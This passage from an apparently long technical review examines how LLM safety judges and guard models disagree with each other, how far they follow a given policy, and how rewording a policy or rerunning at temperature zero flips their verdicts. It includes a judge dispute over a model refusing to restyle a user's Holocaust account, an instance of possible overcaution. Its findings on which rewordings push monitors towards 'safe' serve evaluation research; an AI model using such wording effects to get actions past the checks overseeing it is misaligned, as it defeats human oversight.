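Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Fleiss's kappa for the three was 0.42. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, within the 63% to 88% range that Weng and colleagues found for judges of agent behaviour. The published rates also determine how each pair's disagreements split. The last three columns below are calculated from these rates.

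| Pair | Agreement | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% | 0.34 |
| Claude and Gemini | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% | 0.44 |
| Gemini and o3 | 76.8% | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.50 |

Claude was the strictest judge, which explains part of its disagreement with the others. But strictness alone cannot explain the disagreement, because o3 flagged about one response in ten that Claude accepted, and Gemini and o3 were each the stricter judge in almost half of their conflicts. The figures also imply that all three judges agreed on only about 58% of the responses, since each split verdict produces exactly two conflicting pairs.

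In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. o3 judged the curriculum compliant because it contained no falsehoods. Claude judged it a violation because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. The Model Spec requires factual accuracy, and the judges differed on whether an omission can breach it. In another case, a model explained a simplified method for assessing loan applications. o3 objected that the answer lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude accepted it as educational.

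A third conflict arose because two passages of the Model Spec support different answers. A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved the refusal under a passage that lets a model push back against requests that go against the user's interests. Claude considered it a violation because another passage allows a model to transform text the user supplies. Zhang and colleagues also found outright contradictions. For some risky requests with a possible research use, refusing breaches the instruction to assume good intentions, and complying breaches a safety rule. The spec's author has to decide which passage takes priority in such a conflict, because defining the words more exactly would not resolve it.

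From their own reading of the cases, the researchers concluded that most of the conflicts came from different interpretations rather than oversight. The figures include an unknown amount of chance variation. The rates are also probably higher than they would be for everyday requests, because language models wrote the scenarios to force a choice between two values.

When judges disagree this much, the failure rate depends heavily on how their verdicts are combined. In the scenarios where OpenAI's own models behaved most differently, the responses of all five models failed 9.7% of the time when a majority of judges had to object, and 49.4% of the time when one objection was enough.

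### One rule at a time

It is hard to tell which sentence in a document as long as the Model Spec caused a conflict. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested single rules instead in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as statements such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged 1,000 real chatbot conversations against each rule.

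For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one requiring the response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge dissented in more than 85%. These counts cover the whole panel, so they are not comparable with the pairwise figures above.

To capture how evenly a panel is divided, the researchers used entropy. If a share *p* of the judges finds that a response complies, the entropy is

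H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The measure is 0 for a unanimous panel and 1 for an even split. With five judges, it is 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when two do, so the first dissent raises it much more than the second.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from rules that do not fit the conversation. If someone asks for help with a cover letter, a reader could fail a helpful answer for showing no particular desire to benefit humanity, or pass it because the rule is irrelevant. He et al. point out that the training method for which Anthropic wrote these principles never checks whether a principle applies to the conversation.

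The judges also differed in how broadly they read a rule. The researchers asked each model to judge by a narrow reading, close to the literal text, and by a broad reading, based on the rule's purpose. When these gave opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one matched the verdict the model gave without either instruction. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad reading, but to different degrees. For a few rules, such as one against toxicity and racism, most of them leaned towards the narrow one. A policy author who expects a literal reading may therefore get a broad one for most rules.

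Courts restrict this freedom with canons of interpretation, which are conventions for reading legal texts. He and colleagues wrote twelve instructions modelled on these canons and tested them on the five rules that had divided the judges most. They gave all five judges the same instruction and tested them on 5,000 conversations. Without any instruction, disagreement was at or near its highest for every rule. Nearly every instruction reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule on benefiting humanity. Telling the judges how to read a rule thus reduced disagreement without changing the rule's text, but the rule's author would have to test which instruction suits each rule.

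The researchers also rewrote five rules automatically to minimise disagreement. Average entropy on conversations not used in the rewriting fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. Seven people compared the selected revisions with the originals, and most found no substantial change in meaning.

This result is less impressive than it looks. The experiment doesn't show that different guards would agree on the new text, because a single model, Qwen 2.5, played all twelve readers by following the twelve instructions in turn. One revision also replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture with a ban on promoting or condoning it. A recipe satisfies the new rule but arguably not the old one. Readers will agree more about a rule that almost every response satisfies, but the rule's author may have wanted the stricter version. He et al. acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee that a rule still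 matches its author's intent.

### Policies that depart from a judge's training

The experiments so far assume that a judge's verdict depends on the policy in its prompt, but a judge may instead apply the boundary between safe and unsafe that it learned during training. Two judges that learned similar boundaries could then agree closely even if neither follows the policy they were both given.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this by changing the policy while keeping the content fixed. They ran 13 models, including three specialised safety judges, on human-labelled prompts in five languages. Their policy defines safety by category and severity. For example, a neutral remark about discrimination against women falls under violence and hate but is safe because its severity is low. The researchers could then change which combinations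 of category and severity count as safe, for instance by declaring sexual content acceptable or by prohibiting even neutral remarks in a category.

They call a judge's response to such changes its steerability:

steerability = share of prompts whose verdict differs between the two policies

Steerability is calculated like a flip rate, but a change of verdict is often correct. Suppose a new policy prohibits all requests about alcohol, and 150 of 1,000 previously acceptable prompts concern wine or beer. A judge that follows the policy should change exactly those 150 verdicts, for a steerability of 15%. A judge could also reach 15% by changing the wrong verdicts, so Alloula and colleagues also compared the verdicts with labels derived from the new policy.

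They found that the judges were broadly not steerable and kept relying on the boundary from their training. They proposed that safety training creates a strong association between certain content and the word "unsafe", which an instruction can hardly shift. They predicted that judges would follow a policy better if it asked them to sort the same content into categories named "1" and "2", because those labels carry no such association.

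The judges did use some of the information in their prompts. On 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, while irrelevant explanations made no notable difference. Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges use new information where they had no firm expectation. A policy author can therefore probably teach a judge what a new word means, but will find it much harder to get the judge to allow something it has learned to treat as harmful.

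Majumdar and colleagues obtained a similar result when they gave Bluesky's policy to Llama Guard 4. On posts from verified organisations, none of which the human annotators considered unsafe, the guard flagged 15.3% under its own definition and 4.5% under Bluesky's. On posts that Bluesky had labelled, its recall rose from 53% to 61% with the new policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general model from which Meta developed the guard, reached 96% recall with Bluesky's policy and flagged only 2.0% of the organisations' posts. The guard followed the new policy to some extent, but its specialised training apparently made it worse at applying policies other than its own.

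Shieldstral, a guard trained to accept different policies, missed few of the labelled posts but flagged 34% of the random ones. The human annotators considered only 2.7% of the random posts unsafe. Part of this excess may come from the set-up. The researchers asked Shieldstral ten separate questions about each post, one for each type of violation, and flagged the post if any score reached 0.5, so each extra question added another chance of wrongly flagging a post.

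### A vague term or a faulty reader

Careful people also disagree about words like "rude". If a term has no sharp boundary, guard models may give conflicting verdicts for that reason alone, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to be more consistent than people who read the same text. Testing this objection requires measuring how much people disagree on comparable items.

The Bluesky study includes a human comparison, which partly supports the objection. Before discussion or arbitration, the two human annotators disagreed on 163 of the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled. Gemma and Qwen did not do much worse, disagreeing on roughly 200 of the same posts. Most of the human disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, which Bluesky itself leaves to human moderators.

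The annotators' kappa over the whole benchmark was 0.81. They had first labelled 100 trial posts, discussed every conflict and written a codebook of decision rules for difficult cases, such as artistic nudity and political criticism, so their agreement depended on more than Bluesky's published definitions. A kappa of 0.81 is a fair standard for two guards given equally detailed instructions, but a high one for guards given only a one-sentence definition of "rude".

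The annotators agreed on all 1,000 posts from verified organisations, and Gemma and Qwen flagged none of them. Llama Guard 4 flagged 4.5% of them under the same policy, which is a fault in the guard rather than a result of vague wording.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline for a narrower question, whether a chatbot's response complies with a malicious intent. Two people judged 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses and agreed on 92.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.66. One flagged 161 pairs and the other 103, so about 68 of their 78 disagreements were pairs that only the first had flagged. Most of their disagreement was therefore a difference in strictness. The study's LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a kappa of 0.83 with the first person and 0.67 with the second. By this measure it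 was at least as close to each person as they were to each other, and a higher score against either one would not necessarily make it a better judge.

The study's main finding is that labels for prompts often conflict with labels for whole exchanges, for reasons that have little to do with who reads them. Seven open models answered about 6,000 prompts, and Gemini labelled the responses. The prompts' existing labels matched the labels for the whole exchanges on only 50.5% of 41,944 pairs, with a kappa of 0.06. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.7% of the exchanges were harmful, mostly because the models responded safely. The published rates imply that almost every conflict was a malicious prompt followed by a safe response. Both labels can then be correct, since a request for help breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi is harmful and a refusal is not.

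The prompt labels also mix two definitions. In one source collection, "malicious" means a harmful instruction. In two others, it means a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions and need not ask for anything harmful. Anyone comparing two guards therefore has to check that both classified the same text under the same policy. If one guard classified only the prompt and the other classified the reply, their disagreement does not show that the policy is vague.

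Another way to allow for vagueness is to record it in the labels, as ASSEBench does. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) compiled this collection of agent records in *AgentAuditor*, and Weng and colleagues drew their ambiguous items from it. It contains 2,293 records, each with a human label of safe or unsafe and a flag for borderline cases. Only the 1,476 records about safety also have strict and lenient labels. The other 817 are about security, meaning deliberate attacks on the agent from outside.

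The two standards limit how much disagreement the ambiguous records can explain. A perfectly strict judge and a perfectly lenient judge would disagree only on those records, which are about 10% of the safety records. If two guards disagree on 25% of the safety records, at least 15 percentage points of that disagreement must be on records where both standards give the same label, so one of the guards is wrong there by either standard. On the ambiguous records, a guard follows a recognisable standard if it consistently matches the strict label or consistently matches the lenient one, but not if it switches between them. This reasoning depends on the annotators having identified the ambiguous records correctly. If they missed some, reasonable disagreement on those records would be counted as error.

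A third label, such as "ambiguous", may be a simpler solution, but only if the people using the guard keep it as a separate category. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that forcing borderline cases into a definite label hides the fact that they are borderline. Zhang and colleagues let their judges answer "ambiguous" but then counted that answer as a failure.

It is hard to tell from the verdicts alone whether a term is vague or a guard model misreads it. Distinguishing the two explanations requires an experiment in which they predict different results.

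| Experiment | Result if the term is vague | Result if a guard reads badly |
|---|---|---|
| Several people apply the same text to the disputed items | They disagree too | They largely agree, and one guard differs from them |
| The author defines the disputed term more exactly | The guards' verdicts converge | The conflict persists |
| The author reverses the rule for a clear category | Both guards change their verdicts | One guard keeps its old verdict |

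Each experiment should begin by measuring the guards' jitter, because a verdict that changes when the input is the same supports neither explanation. The people in the first experiment should not have written the policy or conferred beforehand. They should also see undisputed items mixed in with the disputed ones, so that they do not treat every case as difficult.

Under a rule against "commands that destroy data irreversibly", one guard might block the deletion of a build folder that takes nine hours to regenerate, while another allows it. If five programmers also disagree about the command, the wording is probably the cause. The policy writer might then add that data counts as irreversibly lost if recreating it takes more than an hour. If both guards now block the command, the original rule was too vague. If one still allows it, even though its input includes the nine-hour figure, that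 guard is not applying the definition.

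## Rewording the policy without changing its meaning

People often reword policies without intending to change what they allow. For example, an engineer might shorten a clause to fit a prompt, or a lawyer might move the exceptions to the top. If a guard model's verdicts change after such an edit, its block rate depends partly on how the policy is worded.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured how often this happens with LLM judges. The paper is the revised version of *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, the source of the jitter figures given earlier for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their figures show that cosmetic rewording affects judges much less than real changes of policy do, although they conclude that judges react to both "with comparable strength". The effect of rewording is still large enough that a policy author has to account for it.

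### Five rewordings of one policy

The judges labelled each of 500 records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. Of these, 300 came from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, which covers 27 risk scenarios. The base policy lists six kinds of violation, such as sharing user data beyond what the user authorised or taking a consequential action that the user did not verify.

GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 records. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 judged 200 each. Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, but it often returned malformed answers, which left 245 usable judgments. These four are small, cheap models of the kind developers use for automated checks. The researchers later added GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, which judged 200 records.

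For each record, another OpenAI model wrote five rewordings of the policy. The table illustrates the patterns of these rewordings with the rule "The agent must not delete files without permission."

| Pattern | Example | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | "Files must not be deleted by the agent without permission." | Same |
| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from removing files without approval." | Same |
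| Exceptions first | "With permission, deleting files is acceptable. Without it, deletion is a violation." | Same |
| Weaker obligation | "The agent should avoid deleting files without permission." | Slightly changed |
| Safe case first | "An agent that gets permission before deleting files acts properly. Deleting without it suggests unsafe behaviour." | Slightly changed |

Three annotators compared rewordings with the original on six points: the strength of the obligation, what it covers, its exceptions, who has to justify the action, the default verdict when in doubt, and how serious an action must be to count. A rewording passed as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the model rewrote the rest until they did. The annotators also judged 30% of the rewordings that were meant to change the meaning to be equivalent.

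This is a strict test, but it is unclear how many rewordings it covered. Three equivalent rewordings for each of 500 records make 1,500, but Weng and colleagues report annotating 500 pairs in the main study and also state that every equivalent rewording passed. One of their worked examples is also doubtful, because it replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "authorization" with "consent". An unreleased price list is confidential but not private, and a manager can authorise the release of a customer's file without the customer's consent. Some of the flips may therefore be correct responses to a small difference in meaning.

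Each judge saw the original policy three times and each rewording once, at temperature zero, which makes eight calls per record.

### Subtracting the jitter

The next table gives each judge's jitter and excess flip rates. The last column pools the three equivalent patterns.

| Judge | Jitter | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions first | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
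| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

When the policy listed its exceptions first, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 9.5% of its verdicts, or 48 of 500. Rerunning the original policy would have changed about 34, and substituting synonyms changed about 31. Across all 1,500 comparisons, roughly 119 verdicts changed. Rerunning alone would account for 102 of these, leaving about 17 that the rewording could explain. After subtracting the changes expected from rerunning, the pooled rates for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini are statistically distinguishable from zero, but those for the two OpenAI models are not.

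For the judges with high jitter, however, the correction may be too large. Weng and colleagues define a record's reference verdict as the majority of its three identical runs, and they seem to have counted flips against that majority. A single run differs from a majority less often than it differs from another single run. Suppose a judge calls one record unsafe 90% of the time. Two runs differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, but a new run differs from the majority of three others in only about 12%. A rewording with no effect would therefore have an excess flip rate of about −6 percentage points on this record.

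The published odds ratios support the same conclusion. For GPT-5.4-mini, the odds of a changed verdict were 2.38 times as high under a rewording as under repetition. Flip rates of 7.9% for rewording and 6.8% for repetition would give a ratio of only about 1.2. If repetition is measured against the majority verdict, its rate is exactly half the jitter, 3.4%, and the ratio is about 2.4. The same calculation roughly reproduces the odds ratios of the other three small judges. GPT-5.4-mini's true excess rate could therefore be anywhere between 1.1% and 4.5%. Claude Haiku's excess rate hardly changes, because it has so little jitter to subtract.

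The R-Judge records give another reason for doubt. GPT-5.4-mini's pooled excess rate on them was −2.9%, with a confidence interval entirely below zero, while on ASSEBench it was 3.2%, close to the 3.6% of both Claude and DeepSeek. Weng and colleagues attribute the negative figure to higher jitter on R-Judge's short, formulaic records. But jitter should raise both the flip rate and the amount subtracted from it, so high jitter alone would bring the difference to about zero, not below it. Over-correction for jitter would explain the negative figure better. GPT-5.4-mini's advantage over the other small judges therefore comes from 200 records on which the measure seems to work badly.

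### Moving the exceptions to the front

The largest effect the researchers emphasise came from putting the exceptions first, which changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts (about 18 of 200) beyond what jitter explains, with a confidence interval from 3.2% to 14.6%. They call this pattern the universal weakness and give 9.1% as the maximum for any equivalent rewording. Neither statement quite fits the table, because Gemini was more sensitive to a change of sentence structure, at 10.4%.

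In one case study, an agent had retrieved and republished copyrighted public-health material, and the human label was "safe" by both the strict and the lenient standard. DeepSeek also returned "safe" in all three runs of the original policy and with a version that changed the sentence structure, describing the task as harmless retrieval and paraphrasing. It returned "unsafe" with a version that used synonyms and one that put the exceptions first, because the agent had not checked that it was authorised to use the content.

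Weng and colleagues suggest that "is prohibited from" led to a stricter reading than "must not". In their next case, the same substitution changed Claude Haiku's verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", so the phrase has no consistent effect across judges. Both explanations are guesses based on single runs.

Putting the exceptions first may change more than the order of the clauses. The researchers argue that clause order implies no priority and that a judge should apply the whole policy wherever the exceptions appear, but they concede that an exception at the front may be more prominent. The annotators' six points did not include emphasis. The rewording also adds an explicit permission. "The agent must not delete files without permission" leaves open whether deletion with permission is always acceptable, since another clause might still forbid it. The version with the exception first says outright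 that it is acceptable, which gives a judge some reason to be more lenient.

Leaving out the moved exceptions changes the results for most of the judges. The average excess rate over the other two equivalent patterns is about 0.4% for GPT-5.4-mini, 2.3% for Claude Haiku, 0.9% for DeepSeek and 8.1% for Gemini. DeepSeek's excess rate is not distinguishable from zero for either pattern, and Claude's is distinguishable only for the change of sentence structure. Gemini is sensitive to both. Before the experiment, the researchers set 5% as the level at which an effect would matter in practice. Only Gemini's pooled rate exceeds that level, with or without the moved exceptions.

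### A deliberately lenient policy

A judge that ignored the policy would never change a verdict after a rewording. To check for this, Weng and colleagues also wrote strict and lenient versions of the policy and ran each judge with both on 200 ASSEBench records. The two versions cover the same six kinds of violation. Under the strict version, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it is unsafe if the agent has clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm. An agent that shares harmless data without asking anyone therefore breaks the strict rule but not the lenient one. When in doubt, the judge must also choose "unsafe" under the strict version and lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

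Depending on the judge, the switch changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 59%. Of the 516 changes across all five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe. The policy's wording therefore does affect the verdicts, at least where it sets how strict to be. Alloula and colleagues found judges much less responsive when a new policy redefined which content was acceptable. The two results are compatible because an instruction about doubtful cases does not change the judge's criteria for harm.

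The table shows each small judge's response to the lenient policy beside its largest response to an equivalent rewording, which allows a direct test of "comparable strength". The ratio compares the two responses after jitter is subtracted from both. It is approximate because the rewording tests also included R-Judge records.

| Judge | Changed by the lenient policy | Same, clear records only | Largest excess rate from an equivalent rewording | Ratio |
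|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 2.7% | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 6.4% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 9.1% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 10.4% | 3 |

Even the worst rewording had only a twentieth to a third of the effect of the lenient policy. The gap is wider with the pooled rates, and it is nearly twentyfold for DeepSeek. Nearly all the real changes went in one direction.

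The two patterns that changed the meaning slightly support the researchers' claim better. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" gave Claude Haiku an excess flip rate of 4.9% and Gemini one of 6.1%, about the same as their rates for equivalent rewordings. Putting the safe case first gave 6.8% and 9.7%. By these numbers, the two judges did not distinguish a slight change of meaning from none. But a slight change should alter few verdicts anyway, and the annotators found no change in three out of ten of these rewordings. An experiment with several graded steps between the strict and the lenient policy would test the claim better.

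In the column for clear records, on which ASSEBench's strict and lenient labels agree, DeepSeek reversed its verdict on 102 of 150 records when the policy became lenient. Either the two policies that Weng and colleagues wrote lie further apart than the annotators' two standards, or the judges overreacted to the instruction. Weng and colleagues also define a good judge as one whose response is proportional to the change in the policy, but the experiment cannot test this without a human measure of how large the response should have been.

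### Direction of the flips

The excess flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it can hide a consistent push towards one verdict. Putting the safe case first had almost no excess effect on GPT-5.4-mini (0.5%), but significantly more of its verdicts flipped to "safe" than to "unsafe". DeepSeek and Gemini showed the same tendency more weakly. The direction of the flips matters more for a deployed guard than their total, because ten flips split evenly leave the number of blocked actions unchanged, while ten flips to "safe" let ten more actions through.

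Weng and colleagues also inserted irrelevant notes into the policy, such as a version number and a review date. GPT-5.4-mini changed 10.5% of its verdicts, DeepSeek 5.0%, Claude Haiku 3.5% and Gemini 2.5%. The researchers call GPT-5.4-mini the most susceptible, but these rates include jitter. Subtracting it leaves about 3.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and nothing for DeepSeek. The direction of the changes is harder to attribute to jitter, because 35 of the 43 went from safe to unsafe, including nine of DeepSeek's ten. Chance would produce this imbalance only if most of the unstable records were ones the judges normally call safe. The researchers' explanation, that official-looking notes make a policy seem stricter, is plausible.

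### Flips on clear records

Weng and colleagues report that 18% to 43% of all flips occurred on clear records under an equivalent rewording. They call these flips unreasonable. Flips on borderline records are less worrying, since either verdict might be defensible there. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of unreasonable flips and DeepSeek the highest. Without the moved exceptions, the range is 15% to 34%.

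These shares are hard to interpret. Three of the five patterns count as equivalent, and half of GPT-5.4-mini's ASSEBench records were clear. If its flips had been spread evenly over records and patterns, 30% would have counted as unreasonable. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, two thirds of the records were clear, so an even spread would give 40%. The observed shares were 18% for GPT-5.4-mini, 31% for Claude Haiku and 43% for DeepSeek. Much of the gap between GPT-5.4-mini and the others therefore comes from the mix of records each judge received.

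The share of flips that count as unreasonable also doesn't show how many flips there were in total, and it includes flips due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips under equivalent rewordings, but 31% of its flips still counted as unreasonable. Its verdicts on some clear records were unstable, which probably had little to do with the wording.

The excess flip rate on clear records alone is more informative.

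| Judge | Clear records | Ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% |

Gemini's rate on clear records was 6.5%, counting only usable answers. All four rates on clear records are distinguishable from zero. The rates differ little between clear and ambiguous records, although Claude and DeepSeek judged only 50 ambiguous ones. Borderline cases therefore explain little of the sensitivity to wording, and filling half of the ASSEBench sample with ambiguous records did not inflate the excess rates by much.

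A flip on a clear record is an inconsistency, but the new verdict may be correct. In one example, an agent correctly refused an obviously illegal request. The judge labeled this unsafe in every run of the original policy, but safe when the policy listed the exceptions first. The researchers cite the case as a measurement failure, which it is, but the original verdict was as much a failure as the change, because an agent that refuses an illegal request has behaved safely.

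### Changing the judge or changing the words

Replacing the judge had a larger effect than rewording the policy. On the same records under the original text, the three pairs of judges that include Gemini agreed 63% to 73% of the time, and the three pairs among GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek agreed 85% to 88% of the time. Even the closest pair, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku, disagreed on 12.5% of the records, more than the excess effect of any single equivalent rewording on any judge. These comparisons use the majority of three runs, so jitter explains only part of the disagreement.

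The judges also changed their verdicts on mostly different records. The researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of records that flipped for both judges by the number that flipped for at least one. The index was below 0.20 for every pair of judges and below 0.05 for two pairs. Weng and colleagues infer that each model has its own weak spots. But chance flips would also produce a low overlap. If two judges each flipped on a random 15% of the records, the expected index would be about 0.08.

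A small overlap suggests that letting three judges vote could help. Weng and colleagues offer a proof that if three judges flip independently, each with probability *u*, the majority verdict flips with probability at most 3*u*², or 0.75% when *u* = 5%. But the proof assumes that at least two judges must flip to change the verdict, which is true only if the original vote was unanimous. After a two-to-one vote, a single flip can be enough. The published agreement rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek split two to one on about 20% of the records. With 5% independent flips, their majority verdict would then change on about 2.5% of records. Voting would therefore halve the flip rate but require running three judges instead of one, and it would help less if the judges flip mostly on records they already disagree on.

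### A second policy and a later repetition

The researchers repeated the experiment under three other conditions. They reran the same judges later, tested them on 150 records from another collection, ATBench, and replaced the base policy with one organised by ASSEBench's risk categories. The table gives the pooled excess rate for equivalent rewordings, with the rate for moved exceptions in brackets.

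| Judge | Original | Later repetition | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% (2.7%) | 1.9% (2.7%) | −0.9% (−0.5%) | 6.1% (6.4%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% (6.4%) | 2.8% (5.7%) | 1.9% (4.6%) | 0.5% (1.6%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.5% (9.1%) | 4.0% (9.5%) | 3.0% (4.1%) | 4.3% (7.2%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% (6.6%) | 3.2% (2.8%) | 1.7% (1.8%) | 1.9% (2.1%) |

GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to wording of the four small judges under the first policy but the most sensitive under the second, where Claude Haiku was the least sensitive. Claude reacted to wording under the first policy but hardly at all under the second, while its jitter rose from 0.7% to 7.6%. Sensitivity and jitter therefore depend on the policy as well as the model, and a developer has to measure both with the policy that the system will use.

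Gemini's sensitivity to sentence structure, the largest effect in the original table, fell from 10.4% to 2.1% in the later repetition. The researchers note that the providers may have updated their models in between, and with a few hundred records some of the difference could be chance. DeepSeek's response to moved exceptions was the most consistent effect, at least 4% in all four conditions. The placement of exceptions is therefore the first thing for a policy author to keep fixed between versions, whether the effect comes from form or emphasis.

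Weng and colleagues combine their results in a composite score, on which 1 is best:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × *E* + 0.3 × *W* + 0.3 × *C*)

*E* is the pooled excess flip rate, *W* is the share of changes that went the wrong way when the policy became lenient, and *C* is the share of flips under equivalent rewordings that occurred on clear records. DeepSeek's score is 1 − 5 × (0.4 × 0.035 + 0 + 0.3 × 0.434) = 0.28. Of the 0.72 points deducted, 0.65 come from *C*, which depends on the mix of records and includes chance flips. GPT-5.6 Sol loses points only for *C*, but its score of 0.54 still puts it in the band labelled "fragile".

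The researchers acknowledge that they chose the weights by judgement. GPT-5.4-mini came first with almost all of the 2,000 random sets of weights they tried, but this ranking reflects only the results under the first policy. There, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest *E* and *C* of the four small judges, and its *W* was under 1%, against zero for the others. Under the second policy, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.66, ahead of GPT-5.4-mini's 0.64.

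The score's separate components are a better guide than the score itself, because the gap between judges depends heavily on how the score is calculated. The reported scores differ by a factor of more than 20, from 0.70 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.03 for Gemini, but the 0.03 counts each of Gemini's malformed answers to a reworded policy as a flip. Counting only usable answers, Gemini scores 0.41 and the lowest score is DeepSeek's 0.28, which reduces the factor to 2.5. The multiplier of 5 was also chosen so that the worst result would land near zero. With a multiplier of 3, and malformed answers still counted as flips, GPT-5.4-mini would score about 0.82 and Gemini about 0.42, a factor of two.

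### Temperature zero and repeatable verdicts

All of these measurements depend on jitter, which many developers assume setting the temperature to zero removes. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this assumption on a safety-evaluation tool published by Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool uses an LLM judge to decide whether a model passes, but it did not set the judge's temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. On some items near the pass mark, the verdicts from 20 identical runs split almost evenly.

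Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips without eliminating them. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline items still got different verdicts on different runs, even when Tamba restricted the model to the single most probable token at each step. The setting therefore does not guarantee consistent verdicts, but because the seven items were chosen for being borderline, they cannot show how often ordinary verdicts vary.

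At temperature zero a model always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores can vary slightly. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text then builds on a different token. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered the same prompt alone and in batches of several sizes. In a batch of eight copies of the prompt, its output first differed from the solo output at the 58th token, but in the larger batches it matched.

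*Exact on Paper* (2026) found that restarting the same server changed about 25% of the generated texts but only 1.4% of the graded outcomes, since most differences in phrasing left the answer intact. Processing the same requests in a different order changed 1.7% of the outcomes. When the server used a calculation method whose results do not depend on how requests are batched, no texts changed. Developers who run a guard on their own hardware can therefore get fully repeatable verdicts, but those who call a commercial service usually cannot control how the provider batches requests.

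Weng and colleagues measured jitter of up to 6.8% in the main study, several times higher than these figures. The tasks differ, and ambiguous safety records probably produce more near-ties than questions with a correct answer. The temperature setting of zero may also not have taken effect everywhere. The GPT-5 models used as graders in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) accept no temperature below 1. If the same limit applied to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, their high jitter would partly reflect random sampling, even though the researchers had requested zero.

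Such limits are becoming common. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) notes that the open model Kimi K2.6 rejects a temperature of zero, and Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting. This matters because temperature has a large effect on consistency. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

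If the setting is unavailable, a developer can run the judge several times and combine the results. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1. But the average of the five scores ranked the replies equally well at every temperature, and its correlation with their intended order was about 0.88.

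Repetition of this kind removes jitter but not the effect of wording. If a judge consistently applies one version of a policy more strictly than another, the majority verdicts will show the same difference. To average out the wording as well, a developer would have to run the judge on several equivalent versions of the policy. Weng and colleagues list this among the ideas they have not yet tested.

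## Rewording the content that is judged

The text that a guard model checks is phrased differently almost every time, even though the policy's wording can stay the same for years. To measure how much phrasing affects the verdict, researchers keep the guard and the policy fixed and reword only the content. A guard that judges by meaning should return the same verdict on both versions.

### Paraphrased replies

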